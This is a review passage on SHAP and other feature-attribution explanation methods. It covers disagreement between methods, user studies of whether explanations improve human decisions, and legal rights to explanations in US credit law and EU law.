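Two explanation methods can disagree even when both are correct. For example, a gradient and a SHAP score can have opposite signs because they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative only when the methods share a value function, a baseline and a way of altering the inputs. Users should therefore first check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, and then compare what each one substitutes for missing features. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) also examines how the choice of baseline and the way people display the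 scores can cause misreadings. Agreement between SHAP and nuSHAP was often low in 2026, which suggests that the problem persists, although the two tools also use different value functions.

Agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence that they are correct, because they can share the same fault. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem applies to both SHAP and Integrated Gradients, so both could give an input the same positive score and mislead a user who took it to mean that raising the input raises the output.

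Methods can also agree because they perform nearly the same calculation. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) describes a proof that SmoothGrad and a version of LIME for continuous data give the same explanation on average if they use the same random noise. Running both therefore gives a user little more evidence than running one.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to the training objective, so a developer can choose how much the methods will disagree about the finished model. Explanations of such a model match because the developer trained it that way, whether or not they are right.

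## How explanations are used by people and in law

An explanation can describe a model correctly without helping the person who reads it. To test whether it helps, researchers have people make decisions with and without it. People need to see the model's prediction in both cases, or the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, point out that an early study of SHAP had this flaw. Five anaesthetists spotted the risk of low blood oxygen better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with neither, so the improvement may have come entirely from the predictions.

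### Eight versions of the Shapley value

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) avoided this flaw by comparing eight versions of the Shapley value with a control that showed only the model's score. The versions differ in what replaces an absent feature. For each version, the researchers trained a neural network to produce the attributions, much as FastSHAP does, so that differences in software would not affect the comparison.

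The 37 participants completed 3,735 case reviews across five data sets covering maternal health, income, card fraud and two kinds of credit. The screen showed the model's risk score and, except in the control, a bar chart of the four largest attributions with short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated each explanation as clear or confusing. Each person saw several versions in random order, without knowing which was which.

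The table gives the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Accuracy and confidence are relative to seeing no explanation, and clarity is relative to the average explanation.

| Replacement for absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Random values from the whole possible range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
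| Marginal rule | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Marginal rule, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional rule | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Altered cases that get a different decision | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Past cases whose scores fall in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but three clearly raised confidence, with odds ratios of 1.49 to 1.58. An odds ratio of 1.58 would, for example, raise the share of decisions made with strong confidence from 50% to 61%.

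The accuracy estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful gain from any one version. For the highest estimate, 1.19, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 80% of the time without explanations, this interval would put their accuracy with explanations between 76% and 87%. However, the eight estimates fall on both sides of 1, as expected if explanations made no difference.

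Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see the extra confidence as a warning of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it. This is plausible, but they did not report whether explanations made people follow wrong scores more often, which would test it directly.

The usual quality metrics were poor predictors of which explanations people found clear. Replacing absent features with zeros did best on the deletion test but got the worst clarity rating. Using past cases with scores in a chosen range did best on the insertion test and concentrated the credit on the fewest features, but people found it confusing too. When the researchers used such metrics to predict clarity and confidence case by case, none had a positive association with either. Designers often assume that concentrating credit on a few features makes an explanation easier to use, but it was associated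 with lower confidence.

Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and only one of the five data sets concerned fraud. Most participants had no specialist knowledge of the cases they reviewed, although many knew machine learning well. Five of the seven authors work for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. Feedzai doesn't obviously benefit from a finding that explanations fail to help, and the team has published the record of every review.

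### Two experiments with the same three fraud analysts

Professional analysts made all the decisions in two earlier experiments, which also involved Feedzai. In the first, reported in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues gave three analysts real online purchases that were hard for a fraud model to classify. Amarasinghe and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions.

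| Information shown | 2021: accuracy | 2021: seconds per case | 2022: accuracy | 2022: revenue lost | 2022: seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 62.0% | 60 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Transaction and score | 51.0% | 45 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| The same, with SHAP | 59.7% | 46 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| The same, with LIME | 58.6% | 50 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| The same, with random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |

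In 2021 the score made the analysts faster but reduced their accuracy to about that of a coin flip. Adding SHAP seemed to recover most of the loss, though the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant. The analysts did at least as well with no model at all, so comparing only those two rows is not enough to show that SHAP helps.

The 2021 experiment used equal numbers of fraudulent and honest purchases. The 2022 experiment used about 15% fraud, as in the merchant's real data, and let analysts refer doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they do at work. The main measure was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, because letting a fraud through costs the merchant more than blocking an honest customer. Accuracy is a poor measure because approving every purchase would have been right about 85% of the time.

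This time the score raised accuracy, but adding explanations did not raise it further. Explanations also slowed the analysts down. An average decision took 51 seconds with the score alone, and SHAP added 16 seconds. Explanations made of randomly chosen features gave about the same results as real ones. The analysts noticed that the random explanations were worse and reported less confidence when they saw them, but their decisions were no less accurate.

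Real explanations again raised confidence. Analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP and 36% with LIME, although the rise for SHAP was too small to be conclusive. There were only three analysts, and they saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice could account for some of the differences. SHAP was the first kind of explanation they saw, and random features came near the end, when they may have already learned to ignore the panel.

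### How data scientists misread the charts

Data scientists use explanations to find faults in a model before anyone relies on it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted income from census data. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which people can read directly because it adds up a separate curve for each feature.

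The researchers asked about six common problems and had planted several of them in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, so that the model predicted a sudden jump in income at 38. Only four of the 11 participants expressed doubt about the jump. One participant wrote that the chart "clearly shows it... makes sense". On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some said they trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

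Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 more people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model but did not rate it as significantly less ready for use. Respondents read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP charts and found them less tiring.

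Neither part of the study had a group without charts, so we can't tell whether the charts made people better or worse at finding faults. Adebayo and colleagues' study of a flawed dog-breed classifier had such a group, and its explanations made people more cautious.

### Where explanations improved decisions

The strongest contrary evidence comes from two randomised experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In one, 48 workers at a Siemens factory each checked 200 pictures of electronic products for defects. In the other, 113 American radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw an AI score, and about half also saw a heatmap of the parts of the image that had affected the score. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of sound cases that people judged correctly and the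 share of faulty cases that they judged correctly.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Factory workers: correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Factory workers: wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Radiologists: correct AI predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
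| Radiologists: wrong AI predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory workers accepted more of the correct predictions and rejected more of the wrong ones, without taking longer. The radiologists improved only because they accepted more of the correct predictions. They raised fewer false alarms but found no more lesions than before, and they overruled slightly fewer of the AI's mistakes. With a less accurate AI, the same extra trust could have made their decisions worse.

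The factory heatmaps marked where a product looked different from a faultless one, which is close to marking the defect itself. These experiments show that some explanations improve decisions, but they are weak evidence that a chart of SHAP scores would, because the heatmaps did not show Shapley values.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) suggests why tasks differ. Software computes an explanation from the case and the model's prediction, so the explanation adds no information to them. A perfect reasoner who had both would gain nothing from it. An explanation can therefore help only if people don't fully use the information they have.

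Factory workers had about ten seconds per picture and could easily overlook a missing part, but once a heatmap pointed to the spot, they could see whether the part was there. A fraud analyst who reads that the delivery address raised the risk score has usually seen the address already, and has no quick way to check whether it should count against the customer. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the fraud model picked up the same signals as the analysts. Explanations seem most useful when they point people to something they would otherwise miss and can then check. None of the experiments tested this inference directly, and they also differed in their users and type of explanation.

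Guo and colleagues suggest estimating how much decisions could improve before recruiting participants. In an example with hospital data, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. Compared with treating everyone alike, making the best use of each patient's information would improve the average result by about 25%. The explanations carried only a small part of that information, and SHAP and LIME scores carried less than examples of similar patients.

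*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) summarises an experiment on predicting incomes in which examples also did better. When the AI was right, people who saw examples were more accurate than people with no AI help. When the AI was wrong, feature-based explanations tended to make people rely on it too much.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

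The law requires some explanations whether or not they improve decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender that refuses an application must give its reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state the principal reasons specifically. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough.

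The regulation does not require feature scores. According to its official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and a lender may name a factor, such as "length of residence", without saying how it counted against the applicant. But the reasons must be factors that the lender scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. This matters for the choice of value function. The conditional rule gives home ownership credit in the loan model f, but a lender could not properly cite it as a reason for refusal because f doesn't use it.

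Under the commentary, a lender can choose the reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed. The lender can also use other methods that give substantially similar results. If a scoring system simply adds up points for each factor, the differences from the average are Shapley values under the marginal rule, with the comparison group as the background.

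The two methods can give different reasons. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 10 for time in her job.

| Comparison group | Average for income | Average for time in job | Her largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 32 | 18 | Income, by 12 points |
| Applicants who only just passed | 28 | 24 | Time in job, by 14 points |

A lender could therefore give either as the main reason and still be using a method that the commentary accepts.

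The Fair Credit Reporting Act comes closer to requiring a ranking. When a lender rejects an applicant partly because of a credit score from a reporting agency, it must disclose the score and usually up to four key factors that lowered it, in order of their effect. The lender need not say how many points each factor took off. Even a ranking can be hard to produce reliably. Hwang and colleagues found that the leading features often changed when they reran SHAP on the same model.

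In *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, a talk to a group of American insurance regulators, Sheh (2026) advised them to decide what they need an explanation for before choosing a method. Sheh also warned that a SHAP explanation of one case does not let anyone predict how the model will treat the next.

### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. What this required was unclear for years, until the EU Court of Justice clarified much of it on 27 February 2025 in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check.

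The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that a company might meet the requirement by telling the person to what extent different personal data would have changed the result, and it did not ask for feature scores.

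That is a what-if question, and Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that SHAP scores cannot answer such questions reliably. Suppose the lender in the loan example requires 60 points and refuses an applicant who scores 40 because she has a high income but no savings. Under the marginal rule, her Shapley values are +22.5 for income and −7.5 for savings. She can't tell from these values that savings would have raised her score to exactly 60, but one query to the model would show it.

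Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation relies on the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person believes the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The Article does not mention feature scores either. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging whether people are creditworthy but leaves out detecting financial fraud. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. Unlike the GDPR provision, it can cover decisions in which a person made the final decision.

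The Act originally set Article 86 to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the chapter that defines high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on that definition, so anyone relying on the article should check the current consolidated text of the Act.

### When the explainer and the recipient want different things

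Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that methods such as SHAP and LIME suit a company debugging its own model but not a bank explaining to an applicant why it refused a loan. The company wants an accurate explanation, while the bank may prefer one that the applicant cannot challenge. The bank chooses the model, the explanation method and its settings, and the background data. Each choice can change the reasons the applicant receives, and there is usually no single correct choice that she could check them against.

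Their examples use ordinary methods and no deception. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient who got the same prediction from both. In a small artificial example with two groups of people, comparing one person with her own group instead of the whole population moved almost all the credit from one feature to the other. A bank can also choose among explanations of what would have changed its decision. On German credit data, a typical model had more than 100 of these for each person.

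A bank could also go further, because researchers have shown that it is possible to build models whose explanations conceal an input they use.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test its decisions directly, for example by comparing how it treats different groups. This is good advice for an examiner, but it doesn't help a refused applicant, who usually can't query the model. They object mainly to the bank's control over the explanation, not to the Shapley formula. If a regulator fixed the method and the comparison group in advance, the bank would have less freedom to choose a convenient explanation, though it would still choose the model.

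The Dun & Bradstreet ruling limits how far trade secrecy can block outside checks. A company that considers the requested information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person who requested it may see.
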